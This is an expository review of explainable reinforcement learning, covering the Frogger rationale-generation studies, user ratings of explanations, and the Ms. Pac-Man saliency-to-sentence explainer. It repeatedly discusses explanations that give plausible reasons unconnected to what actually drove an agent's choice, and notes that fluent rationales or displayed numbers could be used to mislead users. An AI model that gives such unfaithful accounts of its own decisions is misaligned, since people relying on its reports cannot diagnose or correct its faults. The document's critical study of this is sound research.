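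Asking people to explain their actions can change how well they perform. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) summarises a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which plain thinking aloud did not affect performance, while requests for explanations improved it. But Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment with a simulated forest fire in which people who gave reasons for their actions did worse than people who did not speak. One suggested explanation is that people who must justify themselves look for the option with the best reasons instead of the best option.

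The Frogger researchers called their procedure a think-aloud protocol, but they asked players to explain each move after making it, which by the strict definition is asking for reasons rather than thinking aloud. Their players may therefore have favoured moves that were easy to justify. People also cannot report the steps of a well-practised skill, because they carry them out without attending to them. A player who dodges a truck by reflex and is then asked why will probably give a sensible reason, whether or not it had anything to do with the dodge.

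### Sixty players and a pause after every move

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, built a version of Frogger that collected the explanations automatically:

1. A tutorial shows the player how to play, how to explain a move and how to correct an explanation.
2. The player makes a move, and the game pauses for 10 seconds. Players can take more or less time if they wish.
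3. The microphone turns on, and the player explains the move aloud while speech-to-text software transcribes it.
4. The player reads the transcript and corrects any mistakes.
5. A player who repeats a move for the same reason can press a "redo" button, which reuses the last explanation.
6. After the game, the player steps through all the moves with a replay of each one and edits the explanations again.

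The researchers recruited 60 players online and collected more than 2,000 action-rationale pairs. The task took about 36 minutes on average, including the tutorial and final review, so each player produced roughly one pair a minute. The researchers did not edit the rationales before training.

The pause makes it certain which move each sentence explains, something that is hard to recover from a continuous recording.

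The redo button slightly weakens the match between explanations and moves. Ehsan and colleagues added it because 14 people in a pre-test kept repeating moves and explanations. But traffic moves between hops, so a copied explanation such as "no cars are near me" could become false by the next hop. The training set would then pair that hop with a false explanation that nobody gave for it.

Pausing after every action is only practical in games that can be played in turns, as Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) instead recorded 64 people speaking while they played 25 puzzle games whose rules they had to discover. The recordings cover 136,876 actions, nearly 70 times as many as the Frogger set, from about the same number of people.

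However, most of those actions have no reason of their own. Sometimes a player showed that they had understood a rule only with an interjection, and a language model had to infer the insight from that and the moves that followed. The researchers reviewed 100 of the model's judgements about when a player had recognised a rule and found 97 correct. Liu and colleagues also found that people often explored an unfamiliar situation without any definite hypothesis. The Frogger interface would still have asked for a reason at that point, and a participant trying to be cooperative would have given one.

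In *Game-TARS* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team later used think-aloud recordings to train the game-playing agent itself, which at some steps produces a thought before its action. Players had to voice their thoughts at at least three key moments a minute. The team chose live speech because they considered it nearly impossible to reconstruct a player's thinking from a recording afterwards.

They then used a language model to remove noise from the transcripts and make them more logically consistent, and a program to move each thought to the later action it best matched. This gives the agent cleaner training data, but the data no longer show muddled thoughts, or thoughts that did not lead to the next action, as they occurred. The Frogger transcripts still contained the players' muddled thinking, and the network learned some of it.

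### Two views of the board

Ehsan and colleagues' network read sequences, so they converted the game board into a line of symbols, each showing what was in one cell of the grid, such as a car, a log or the frog. They added the frog's position, the action it had just taken and the number of lives left. In the workshop version, the input was always 261 symbols long. The network had an input vocabulary of 491 symbols and an output vocabulary of 1,104 English words, less than a tenth of the vocabulary in Camburu and colleagues' network.

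The encoder's running summary of this line is a list of 256 numbers. The team built the encoder from gated recurrent units, or GRUs, because they had little training data. At each symbol t, a GRU computes a candidate summary h̃_t and mixes it with the previous summary h_{t−1}:

h_t = (1 − z_t)h_{t−1} + z_t h̃_t

The network computes each entry of the gate z_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current symbol and the previous summary. Where an entry is close to 0, the summary keeps its old content, so the network can learn to retain information about a nearby truck while it reads a long run of empty road. The decoder also uses GRUs, with attention added. The team trained the whole network for 100 passes through the data.

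They gave the generator two kinds of input. The focused-view generator received only a 7 by 7 window around the frog. They had found that their Q-learning agent could play well with a limited window, so they gave this generator the same view as the agent. The complete-view generator received the entire board, which they hoped would lead to rationales about longer-term plans.

For the complete view, the researchers also gave each cell a 20% chance of being replaced with a dummy value. This makes it harder for the network to rely on coincidences. If several players who talked about safety happened to have a log in the top corner of the screen, a network trained without this masking might learn to write about safety whenever a log appeared there.

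Masking may have a drawback, though. If a player's explanation mentioned two cars, each filling one cell, the probability that both stay visible is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. In the remaining cases, training pushes the network to mention at least one car that is missing from its input, which amounts to training it to hallucinate. Masking also makes the two generators harder to compare, because any difference in their sentences could come from the wider view, the masking or both.

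In one of the paper's examples, the frog moves right. The focused-view generator's rationale begins "I had cars to the left and in front of me" and attributes the move to avoiding them. For the same move, the complete-view generator produced "I moved right to be more centered" and added that this left more time to react to a car from either side. Both rationales are clear and plausible, and a player could have had both reasons. The difference between them came from the input the researchers had chosen for each generator.

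The results were less clear-cut when the frog moved left. The focused-view generator produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The complete-view generator's explanation began with a worry that "the logs and top or not going to reach me in time" and ended with a plan to jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen."

The speech-to-text software probably caused these mistakes. "Law" sounds like "log" and "or" sounds like "are", and another complete-view rationale contains a warning about "laws" that have to be aligned. If the software was the cause, the players missed the mistakes twice, once during the game and once in the final review, and the network then learned them as ordinary English. To the network, "log" and "law" are vocabulary entries that tend to follow similar words, and its training doesn't connect either one to a floating object.

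### Does a rationale have to report the decision?

Ehsan and colleagues base their definition of a rationale on human thinking. They write in the 2019 paper that rationales do not necessarily reveal the agent's true decision process, while the workshop paper states outright that rationales do not reveal it.

The researchers defend such rationales by comparing them to the reasons people give. A person can communicate effectively by offering a plausible motive for an action, even without conscious access to the process that produced it. A non-expert can also use a sentence about cars far more easily than a list of Q-values, and the researchers expected human-like explanations to increase satisfaction, confidence and rapport. The method works with any agent whose states and actions a program can serialise, and it gives a rationale for every action, which no set of predicates can do.

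The team first called the method "rationalization", then renamed it "rationale generation" to place agency with the person interpreting the explanation rather than the machine producing it. They also changed the name because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses for something controversial. The old term was a useful warning, though, because a rationalization is a reason given after the fact, and the network still produced its reasons that way.

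The agent's explanations are less like people's than they seem. When a player says they moved right to avoid a truck, a listener can reasonably expect them to avoid trucks in future. Even if the player reconstructed that reason afterward, the same person gave it and will make the next move. In the Frogger system, one network generates the explanation, and the agent chooses its next move using a separate table of values. The network learned from players' reasons for their own moves, and nothing in its training ties its explanations to what caused the agent's moves.

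Two hypothetical agents make the problem concrete. Both are in the same state, with cars to the left and in front:

| Invented Q-values | Left | Up | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −3.5 | −4.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Agent B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Both agents move right. Agent A has learned that moving towards the cars is disastrous, while agent B has not learned this and prefers right only slightly. The rationale generator receives the board and the action but not the values the agents assign to each move. With the same weights and the same method of choosing words, it therefore gives both agents the same explanation, that they moved right to avoid the cars. This is a fair account of agent A's move but falsely reassuring about agent B, because a small change in agent B's values would send the frog into the traffic.

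A Q-table makes this easy to check. An experimenter can remove the cars from the state and look up whether the agent would still move right. This is the same kind of test as deleting a cyclist from a simulated street, and it takes only one lookup. It would also settle whether Ehsan and Riedl were right to write in 2020 that the focused-view configuration accurately reflects what the agent is considering. A shared window shows which cells were available to the agent, but not which ones affected its choice.

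Ehsan and Riedl expected the complete view to use information about the state that the agent's algorithm was not considering. If a rationale cites a log outside the agent's window, we know without a test that the agent was not responding to that log in that state. The rationale may still describe the log accurately and may be good advice for a human player.

The difference matters most when the agent makes a mistake. Players' reasons include no examples like "I moved up because my value for this state was wrong," so a generator trained on them will produce something a player might have said, which could make a fault look like a strategy. Georgia Tech's 2019 announcement still presented the system as a way to convey "the motivations behind its actions" and to explain errant behaviour. The paper's conclusion also refers to agents that communicate the motivations for their actions, which is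 a stronger claim than its definition of a rationale allows.

Ehsan and colleagues reply that rationale generation gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making in exchange for real-time responses, which suits people who work alongside an agent. People who need a deeper or more technical explanation may need other explanation or visualisation techniques as well.

That is a reasonable division of labour, but accessibility is a better argument for it than speed, at least for a passenger or teammate. Reading a handful of Q-values takes less time than generating a sentence. The hard part is turning those values into something a person can understand, and using players' speech avoids that problem without solving it. Accessible explanations of this kind do not help someone who is trying to repair the agent, and people often ask for explanations because something has gone wrong.

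Riedl's own laboratory later tried to recover the missing link. Alabdulkarim and colleagues, a team that includes Riedl, state that rationales "do not guarantee faithfulness" and propose extra models that learn alongside the agent. Each of these influence predictors follows one source of reward, c, such as the goal or the stairs:

U_c(s_t, a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + γ max U_c(s_{t+1}, a′)

This is close to the rule for Q-values, except that it counts reward from only one source and ignores whether that reward is positive or negative. The result measures how strongly that source influences a state. If falling down the stairs carries a 10-point penalty and γ is 0.9, the stairs have a strength of 10 one step away, 9 two steps away and about 5.9 six steps away.

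When a person asks why the robot went down instead of up, the system simulates both routes and compares the average strengths along each. If the stairs are more prominent on the upward route, it outputs "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." People who read this kind of explanation predicted an agent's actions better than people who read other standard kinds.

The mention of stairs in that sentence comes from the agent's own training experience, which no player's remark about Frogger could provide. The explanation is still only indirectly linked to the agent's choice, because the predictors learn from the same moves and rewards as the policy but don't help choose actions. The system also needs a simulator or a model of the world to work out the two routes. Someone has to name the sources of reward and write the phrases that go with them, so the mention of fear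 is the researchers' wording. The researchers had returned to something very like a template to get closer to the cause of the agent's actions.

With players' own speech, the researchers could also no longer use the grammar to score accuracy. In 2017 each situation had a rule that counted as correct, but in 2019 a single hop could have many good explanations and no single correct one, so the researchers relied entirely on human judges. The judges watched five moves made by human players, not the agent, and most preferred the complete-view rationales in a direct comparison.

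## How people judged the Frogger agents' reasons

Human judges had rated the Frogger rationales from the start. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, asked 53 adults to imagine that they were stuck inside a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. The robots crossed a redrawn Frogger board. All three made exactly the same moves and differed only in how they accounted for them:

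- The first gave rationales from the network that had learned from a grammar.
- The second declared its action, as in "I will move right".
- The third displayed its utility values without any words.

Participants watched six videos, three of successes and three of failures, then ranked the robots by how satisfying their explanations were. The robot that gave reasons received the most first places, the declaring robot the most second places, and the numerical robot the most third places.

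People clearly tended to rank the robots in a similar order, but they were far from unanimous. A Friedman test, which checks whether rankings like these could come from people with no shared preference, gave a statistic of 45.481 (p < 0.001). With no shared preference, each robot's average rank would be close to 2. The statistic grows as the averages move apart and would reach 106 if all 53 people ranked the three robots in the same order, so the result was 43% of the maximum. In pairwise comparisons, people ranked reasons above declarations (p = 0.0059) and numbers (p < 0.001), and declarations above numbers (p < 0.001).

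People who liked the first robot often wrote that it told them why it was doing things. Others liked its personality, and one felt it was more like a friend than a robot. A minority preferred the declaring robot. One of them complained that the first robot "talks too much", another called the declaring robot "nice and simple", and a third wanted a mixture of the two.

The declaring robot's template had a slot for the action but none for a reason. Its loss shows that people prefer a reason to no reason. A fair test of templates would need a robot that filled in a sentence such as "I moved right because [obstacle] was ahead of me." The researchers could have built one from their grammar, which produced sentences similar to the first robot's rationales.

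### Generated, random and hand-picked rationales

The 2019 networks learned from players' own speech. To find out how their output compared with what players had said, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 128 people and split them into two equal groups. Everyone watched five short videos, each showing one move by the frog with three rationales beside it:

- a generated rationale, from the focused-view network in one group and the complete-view network in the other
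- a rationale picked at random from everything the players had said
- the best human rationale for that move, which three researchers had chosen unanimously

Participants used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed with four statements about each rationale: it made them confident in the character's ability to do its task, it looked as if a human had made it, it adequately justified the action, and it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

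Both networks' rationales scored significantly higher than the random ones on all four statements, and the best human rationales scored higher still. The random rationales were easy to beat, as the researchers acknowledged. They came from people but described some other moment in the game, so they could mention a log when the frog was on the road. The networks' higher scores show that their sentences fitted the scene.

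The complete-view rationales were rated closer to the human ones than the focused-view rationales were (p = 0.005). The gap was smaller partly because the complete-view rationales got higher ratings, and partly because people rated the human rationales lower when they saw them next to complete-view ones. The human sentences were the same in both groups, and only the network that supplied the generated sentence differed. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that people rated the three rationales relative to one another.

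Suppose, using invented figures, that human rationales average 4.5 when rated beside focused-view rationales, which average 3.5, and 4.2 when rated beside complete-view rationales, which average 3.8. The gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, but half of that change comes from higher scores for the generated text and half from lower scores for the same human sentences. A small gap between a network and a person in a side-by-side test is therefore a poor measure of how close the network has come to human quality.

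Participants' comments also make some ratings hard to interpret. When rating human-likeness, some people took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others assumed that only a human could write without errors, so the same mistake could raise or lower a network's rating.

One participant judged the statement about understanding by asking, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" That measures how well a rationale agrees with the reader's own guess. The moves in the videos also came from human players, so a high rating could not mean that people had understood how the Q-learning agent chose its moves.

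People could notice when a rationale was wrong about the scene. One participant lost confidence because some rationales mentioned objects that were not there or got the order of events wrong. So the ratings give some information about accuracy, at least for things visible on the screen, but none about faithfulness. In 2017 the team had proposed adding more and more errors to the rationales to see when confidence would fall, but the 2019 study included only the extreme case of a randomly chosen sentence.

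### Short and long rationales

A third study compared the two networks directly. Ehsan and colleagues showed 65 new participants the same generated rationales, this time with focused-view and complete-view versions side by side, and asked which style they preferred in three respects:

| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
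| Which would you want from a robot that had just made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an action that was unexpected but not wrong? | 18 | 45 |

All three differences were significant (p < 0.001). Every participant said the styles differed mainly in their level of detail and clarity. One guessed that the complete-view rationales took "the entire picture" into account, without knowing that the network that produced them had received the whole board.

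The complete-view rationales also tended to be longer. In one of the paper's examples, the focused-view network's rationale for moving the frog down is "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." The complete-view rationale for the same move is almost three times as long. It gives the reason that a log would not arrive in time and includes a plan for the next jumps. The study cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of planning because the options did not include a long rationale about nearby traffic.

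Many participants valued the detail in the longer rationales because it seemed to reveal a plan. One hoped that knowing the plan would help them catch mistakes before the robot made them. Others tolerated grammatical errors to get the extra information. Those who preferred the short rationales thought that anyone could understand them regardless of education, or that faults would be easier to find one step at a time. The researchers suggest using short rationales for routine moves and longer ones after a failure or a surprise.

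That advice is reasonable for keeping a companion informed but risky after a failure. The agent does not use the reasoning in its rationales to choose its moves, so correcting that reasoning would not change them. Yet one participant wanted the long rationales because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning." The people who wanted diagnostic detail also preferred the complete-view text, which can cite parts of the board that the agent never received.

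The questions about mistakes and surprises were also hypothetical. Participants imagined a companion robot and chose the style they would like from it, but they never had to use either style to find a fault. In Winikoff's survey, people trusted long explanations less than short ones, which suggests that the preference for detail may not carry over to other tasks. His long explanations listed conditions that did not affect the choice, while the long Frogger rationales added a plan.

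### People with and without AI training

In *The Who in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared people who knew something about AI with people who did not, which the 2017 study had not done. They used a similar set of three robots and recruited 96 undergraduates taking an AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups did not differ significantly in age or level of education.

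The story was again about stranded explorers who needed food, with rolling boulders and a river of lava in place of the traffic and water. All three robots followed the same sequence of moves from a Q-learning agent. The numerical robot showed the agent's Q-values without labels, so viewers did not know what the numbers were or which action each belonged to. After watching each robot succeed and fail, participants ranked the robots in five ways and explained their rankings.

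The table gives the p-values for comparing the robot that gave reasons with the one that only declared its actions. Wherever the difference was significant, people preferred the reasons.

| Ranking | AI students | No AI training |
|---|---|---|
| How understandable its explanations were | < 0.001 | 0.187 |
| Confidence in its ability | < 0.001 | 0.362 |
| Intelligence | < 0.001 | no preference among the three robots |
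| Friendliness | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | < 0.001 | 0.083 |

With both groups combined, the odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the robot that gave reasons as for the declaring robot. The AI students clearly preferred the robot that gave reasons over the declaring robot on every measure, but the non-experts significantly preferred it only on friendliness, even though the researchers had promoted rationales as a form of explanation for non-experts.

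Their comments suggest that people without AI training liked the declarations because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it had announced. One was reassured that "nothing crazy is going on", and others took the robot's brevity as a sign that it knew what it was doing. Some of the first robot's appeal had little to do with reasons, since participants also enjoyed lines that gave no information about the boulders or lava, such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!"

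These results weaken the claim that people without technical knowledge generally prefer a rationale to a plain statement of the action, but they do not disprove the 2017 finding. A non-significant difference among 83 people could still be real, and the 2017 participants ranked their satisfaction, which the 2024 participants did not do. The two groups in 2024 may also have differed in ways besides training, such as familiarity with technology.

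Both groups also trusted the numbers more than they had reason to. The students found the declaring robot easier to understand than the numerical one (p = 0.002) but ranked the numerical robot as more intelligent (p = 0.011). Many assumed that numbers meant a sound method behind the moves, although both robots used the same method. Some untrained participants judged the numerical robot intelligent because they could not understand it.

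Some students expected to debug the robot with the numbers. They couldn't have done so with the unlabelled values on the screen, but labelled Q-values could at least show when the robot had nearly chosen a different action. Ehsan and colleagues propose a hybrid in which a person reads the sentence first and can then expand it to see the Q-values behind it.

In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) use the study as an example of an explanation that causes harm even though the team did not intend to mislead anyone with the numbers. They point out that someone who wanted to deceive people could exploit the same trust by displaying manipulated numbers. Fluent rationales carry a similar risk, since a designer could choose sentences that inspire confidence regardless of how the agent works.

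### Satisfaction and understanding

None of these studies asked people to predict what the agent would do next, so it is unclear whether the rationales improved anyone's understanding. People's satisfaction with an explanation is a weak substitute for a test of what they understood. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave 189 people a task in which they chose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. During practice, a third received no explanations. Another third received placebic explanations, which look like reasons but add no information, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The rest received informative explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments.

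In a test without help, the group that had read informative explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years. The placebic group missed it by 3.05 years, which was significantly worse than the informative group and no better than the 2.87 years of people who had read no explanations. Both groups were equally satisfied with the program that explained the answers, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same team's earlier study of chess puzzles, also found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two kinds of explanation.

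A pension calculator is not an agent in a game, but Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found a similar gap in Ms. Pac-Man. They trained four agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. Then they showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Guessing would give 25% correct. Participants also rated how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the goal:

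| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The sentence describing the next action is close to the explanation the declaring robot gave. Participants rated it almost as highly as the videos, but after reading it they identified the goal barely more often than chance. When they were "very confident" after reading it, they were right only 20.8% of the time. One action often fits several goals, so the test put that kind of explanation at a disadvantage. Still, participants' ratings did not reflect how little they had learned from it.

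People can prefer one form of explanation but understand an agent better from another, even when the content is the same. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) presented one policy for a simulated highway car as a decision tree, as template sentences, as a more readable version of those sentences, and as program code. The 231 participants rated text as significantly more usable than the tree, but those given the tree predicted the car's actions better. Tambwekar had also worked on the 2019 Frogger study. A similar result for Frogger would mean that people liked the rationales because they were easy to read, but would have learned more from a less pleasant display.

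The Frogger team could have tested whether the rationales helped people predict the agent's moves. They could have shown people several moves with rationales, then a new board, and asked which way the frog would go. One control group would see the moves without text, and another would see them with template sentences that gave reasons. The test would need boards on which the agent plays differently from a person, because on other boards people could predict the move by imagining what they would do.

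In the later study of influence predictors, Alabdulkarim and colleagues did test prediction. They found that people rated the explanations that had helped them most with prediction as more understandable and satisfying. Ratings and understanding can therefore agree, but the researchers needed a prediction test to show this.

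## The Ms. Pac-Man explainer: a network trained on template sentences

The Frogger network learned its reasons from players, who could not see the agent's values. Researchers working with Ms. Pac-Man, another arcade game, instead measured how much each object on the screen affected the agent's value for its chosen move. They wrote rules that turned these measurements into template sentences and trained a network on those sentences. In the game, Pac-Man runs through a maze eating dots and the occasional cherry while avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible for a short time.

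*Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020) presents the rule-based explainer and the network that learned from it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues had described an earlier version of the network in *Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*.

### Hiding one object at a time

The measurements use a technique from Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. Their agent's neural network takes in the screen and estimates a Q-value for each possible move. To measure the influence of an object o, a program paints over it in the background colour and runs the network again:

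w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

Here s is the real screen, s_o is the screen without the object, and a is the move the agent chose. If w is positive, the object raises the reward the agent expects, as food usually does, and if w is negative, the object lowers it. The 2020 explainer subtracts in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign of w. An object saliency map is a picture that shades each object according to w.

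Iyer and colleagues tested whether such maps help people predict the agent's next move. Forty people watched clips of the game and then saw either three screenshots or the matching saliency maps. They predicted 56.5% of moves correctly from screenshots and 58.0% from maps, not a significant difference. The maps helped in some situations. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would keep going down towards some dots.

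The maps left out walls and did not show what each object was, so readers had to work out the reason for a move themselves. As a next step, Iyer and colleagues proposed explaining moves in sentences such as "I chose to go right to avoid the ghost".

### From Q-values to a sentence

The rule-based explainer builds such sentences in five steps:

1. It masks each object in turn and records the change in the Q-value of the chosen move.
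2. It keeps at most four important objects.
3. It sorts them by whether the move fits what a person would expect, such as moving towards food or away from a ghost.
4. It fills a template with the move and the objects.
5. If no object fits the expected pattern, it skips the frame and gives no explanation.

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction where it can only go up or left, and it goes up. The Q-values below are invented.

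| Object hidden | Where it is | Q(up) | Q(left) | w for up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0 | 9.0 | – |
| Energy pill | up | 7.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 |
| Ghost | left | 12.5 | 13.5 | −2.5 |
| Cherry | left | 8.8 | 6.8 | +1.2 |
| Dot | up | 9.2 | 8.9 | +0.8 |
| Second ghost | far away | 10.1 | 9.1 | −0.1 |

The second ghost has the smallest effect, so the program drops it and keeps the other four objects. Moving up takes Pac-Man towards the pill and the dot and away from the nearby ghost, as a person would expect, but it also takes him away from the cherry. A simple template that uses only the objects that fit those expectations would produce "Pac-Man moves up to eat the energy pill and the dot and to avoid the ghost."

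Suppose the only important objects are a ghost above Pac-Man and a cherry to the left, and the agent still goes up. Neither object fits the pattern, so the program skips the frame. Someone watching would probably want this move explained more than the first one.

The rules could explain fewer than a quarter of the frames. This figure measures the kind of gap that the highway car's predicates left when it moved aside for an ambulance. The unexplained frames are not a random sample, because the explainer produces a sentence when the agent's move looks sensible to the people who wrote the rules and tends to produce none when the move looks strange.

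For some strange moves, a template can produce a true sentence that leaves out what an engineer needs to know. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent that moved left towards a ghost. The agent's saliency map showed that it was responding to a dot on the far side of the ghost, not to the ghost. A template could truthfully report that the agent went left to eat the dot, but it could not report that the agent had failed to respond to the ghost, because it has slots only for objects that affected the value.

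### Did the named object decide the move?

The template's content comes from the agent's own Q-values, so it is more likely to be faithful than the Frogger rationales. But w measures only how an object changes the value of the chosen move, and an object can change the value of every move without affecting which one the agent chooses.

In the invented example, hiding the energy pill has the largest effect, but it lowers both Q-values by 3, so Pac-Man would still go up. The nearby ghost is the only object in the table whose removal changes the decision, making left the better move. Even so, the sentence also lists the pill and the dot as reasons.

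Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found this problem in chess, where removing the white queen changed the values of all moves even though the queen had no part in the tactic. Their method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(up) = e^Q(up) / (e^Q(up) + e^Q(left))

In the example, P(up) is 0.73 both on the full screen and without the pill, so the pill scores 0. Without the ghost, P(up) falls to 0.27, a drop of 0.46. With more than two moves, SARFA also gives a lower score to objects that mainly change how the other moves compare with one another.

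In a study by Puri and colleagues, forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps and 57% without any map. But a better map of one decision may still reveal little about an agent's aims. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people shown images highlighted by SARFA did no better than chance at identifying the agent's goal.

Masking can also mislead by creating unusual screens. Dots disappear in normal play, but training may never have included a screen with a missing ghost, so the network's Q-values for such a screen may mean little. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, therefore changed the state of the game itself. They used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, to test whether enemies stand out on saliency maps because the agent has learned to watch for those nearby. Across 1,000 frames, they found no substantial correlation between an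 enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

That result came from a different agent, so it does not show that the Ms. Pac-Man sentences are wrong. It does show that masking is not enough to justify the phrase "to avoid the ghost". The phrase implies that the agent has learned what ghosts do and is keeping its distance, but masking shows only that the ghost's pixels affect a number.

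An explanation like the one about the pill could send an engineer to the wrong part of the agent. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to have a coding agent repair a deliberately broken game-playing or control agent, and to score each explanation method by how well the repaired agent performs. They have not yet run the experiment, but they predict that some methods will do worse than no explanation, because those methods confidently report a real symptom that did not cause the fault.

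### The network that imitates the rules

To cover the remaining frames, the researchers trained a network on 19,419 of the rule-generated sentences and tested it on 2,006 others. The network takes game frames, a position map and saliency maps as input. Like the first Frogger network, which learned from a grammar, it learned from the output of hand-written rules.

The network in Wang and colleagues' earlier version receives five consecutive frames, each 224 by 224 pixels. Because the maze fills most of the picture, screens from the same game look nearly identical, and standard networks designed for photographs extracted almost the same features from all of them. So the researchers built an encoder with larger filters, 10 by 10 pixels, which condenses the frames into 90 small feature maps. The decoder is a GRU with attention, as in the Frogger system, so the network can use different parts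 of the screen when producing the words "left" and "ghost".

The 2020 network's BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.834 on its training sentences and 0.501 on the test sentences. The earlier version scored 0.786 and 0.493. The test sets differed slightly, but the extra inputs do not seem to have helped much with new frames, even though the sentences came from rules applied to the same kind of saliency data.

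A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret when every sentence comes from a template. If the reference is "Pac-Man moves up to avoid the ghost" and the network writes "left" instead of "up", the shares of matching n-grams are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, which gives a score of 0.49. A network that got the direction wrong in every such sentence would therefore score about the same as one that wrote half of its sentences perfectly and matched none of the reference words in the other half.

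Wang and colleagues also counted individual words, which is more informative. The network that did best on directions gave the same direction as the rule-made sentence in 88% of training frames but only 64% of test frames. Guessing among four directions would give about 25%. The frames came from 30 games, and the researchers chose the training frames at random. Many test frames therefore probably came from the same games as training frames, which should have made the test easier. The drop suggests that the network had partly memorised its training frames.

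The network's accuracy varied by object. On the test frames, it matched the rules' mentions of dots almost perfectly, perhaps because nearly every sentence contains one. When a rule-made sentence mentioned a dangerous ghost, the network's sentence did so only 47% of the time. Of the network's mentions of dangerous ghosts, 43% had no counterpart in the rule-made sentence. These may not all be hallucinations, since some of the ghosts may have been on the screen but unimportant. The network did far worse with cherries, mentioning one only 2% of the time when the rule-made sentence did.

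*Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* includes an example in which the rule-made sentence describes Pac-Man moving up, but the network's sentence describes it moving left. The rules already covered this frame, so the network added no coverage and replaced a correct direction with a wrong one. A program could have avoided this mistake by copying the agent's recorded move into the sentence and using the network only to generate the reason.

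Even perfect agreement with the rules would not show that the explanations are faithful. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes this point about a language model that names the type of intervention it has chosen. Reinforcement learning raised the model's agreement with the correct labels from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but the paper warns against treating such an increase as evidence that the stated reasons reflect the model's internal reasoning.

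### Ratings from two separate groups

The researchers also asked two groups of people to rate the explanations, and both rated the sentences slightly higher than saliency maps. One group gave the rule-based sentences an average of 5.11 and the maps 4.89. The other gave the learned sentences 5.08 and the maps 4.93.

Different groups rated the two explainers, so the scores of 5.11 for the rules and 5.08 for the network don't establish that the rules were slightly better or that the network had nearly caught up. The groups' ratings for saliency maps differed by 0.04, more than the 0.03 between the two kinds of sentence, so the whole gap could exist because one group rated slightly more generously. The Frogger study had also found that people rate an explanation partly by comparison with whatever appears beside it.

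The rule-based explainer has a further advantage in such a test, because people can rate it only on frames for which it produces a sentence. Its score of 5.11 leaves out more than three quarters of the frames, for which it would have given users no explanation.

The ratings also don't measure whether people understood the agent. *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a more demanding task in Ms. Pac-Man. They had to work out a decision tree's move from the tree and the game state, and the study recorded their accuracy, response time and trust. This task still tests whether people understand the tree, not the original policy. The two must make different decisions in some states, because the tree plays better.

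### The other three quarters of the frames

The researchers conclude that the learned model is more flexible and generalises better than the rules. It does cover more, since it produces a sentence for any frame. But the BLEU score cannot show that these sentences are right. Every test frame needed a reference sentence made by the rules, so the test frames all came from the minority that the rules could explain. The test measured whether the network could imitate the rules on new frames of that kind.

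The rules produced at least 21,425 sentences for training and testing. If they covered less than a quarter of the frames in those games, they skipped more than 64,000 frames, none of which could contribute to the BLEU score.

The network is also likely to give misleading explanations for the skipped frames, because it learned only from moves that fitted a person's expectations, and every training sentence gave a sensible reason. If Pac-Man runs into a ghost for no apparent reason, the network, like the Frogger generator, will probably still produce a sensible reason, such as eating a dot or avoiding a different ghost. The rules would have produced no sentence, which at least signals that something unusual has happened.

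Suppose, generously, that every rule-made sentence is true and that the earlier network's 64% accuracy on directions holds for all frames. Out of 100 frames, the rules explain at most 25 and leave 75 unexplained, while the network gives the right direction for 64 and the wrong one for 36. The network does less harm if a false explanation is less than 75/36, or about 2.1, times as harmful as silence. If its accuracy on the skipped frames is only 40%, it makes 54 errors and the threshold falls to about 1.4. Errors in naming objects would lower it further. The network might still be the better choice for a spectator, but an engineer investigating a fault would probably be better off with the rules.

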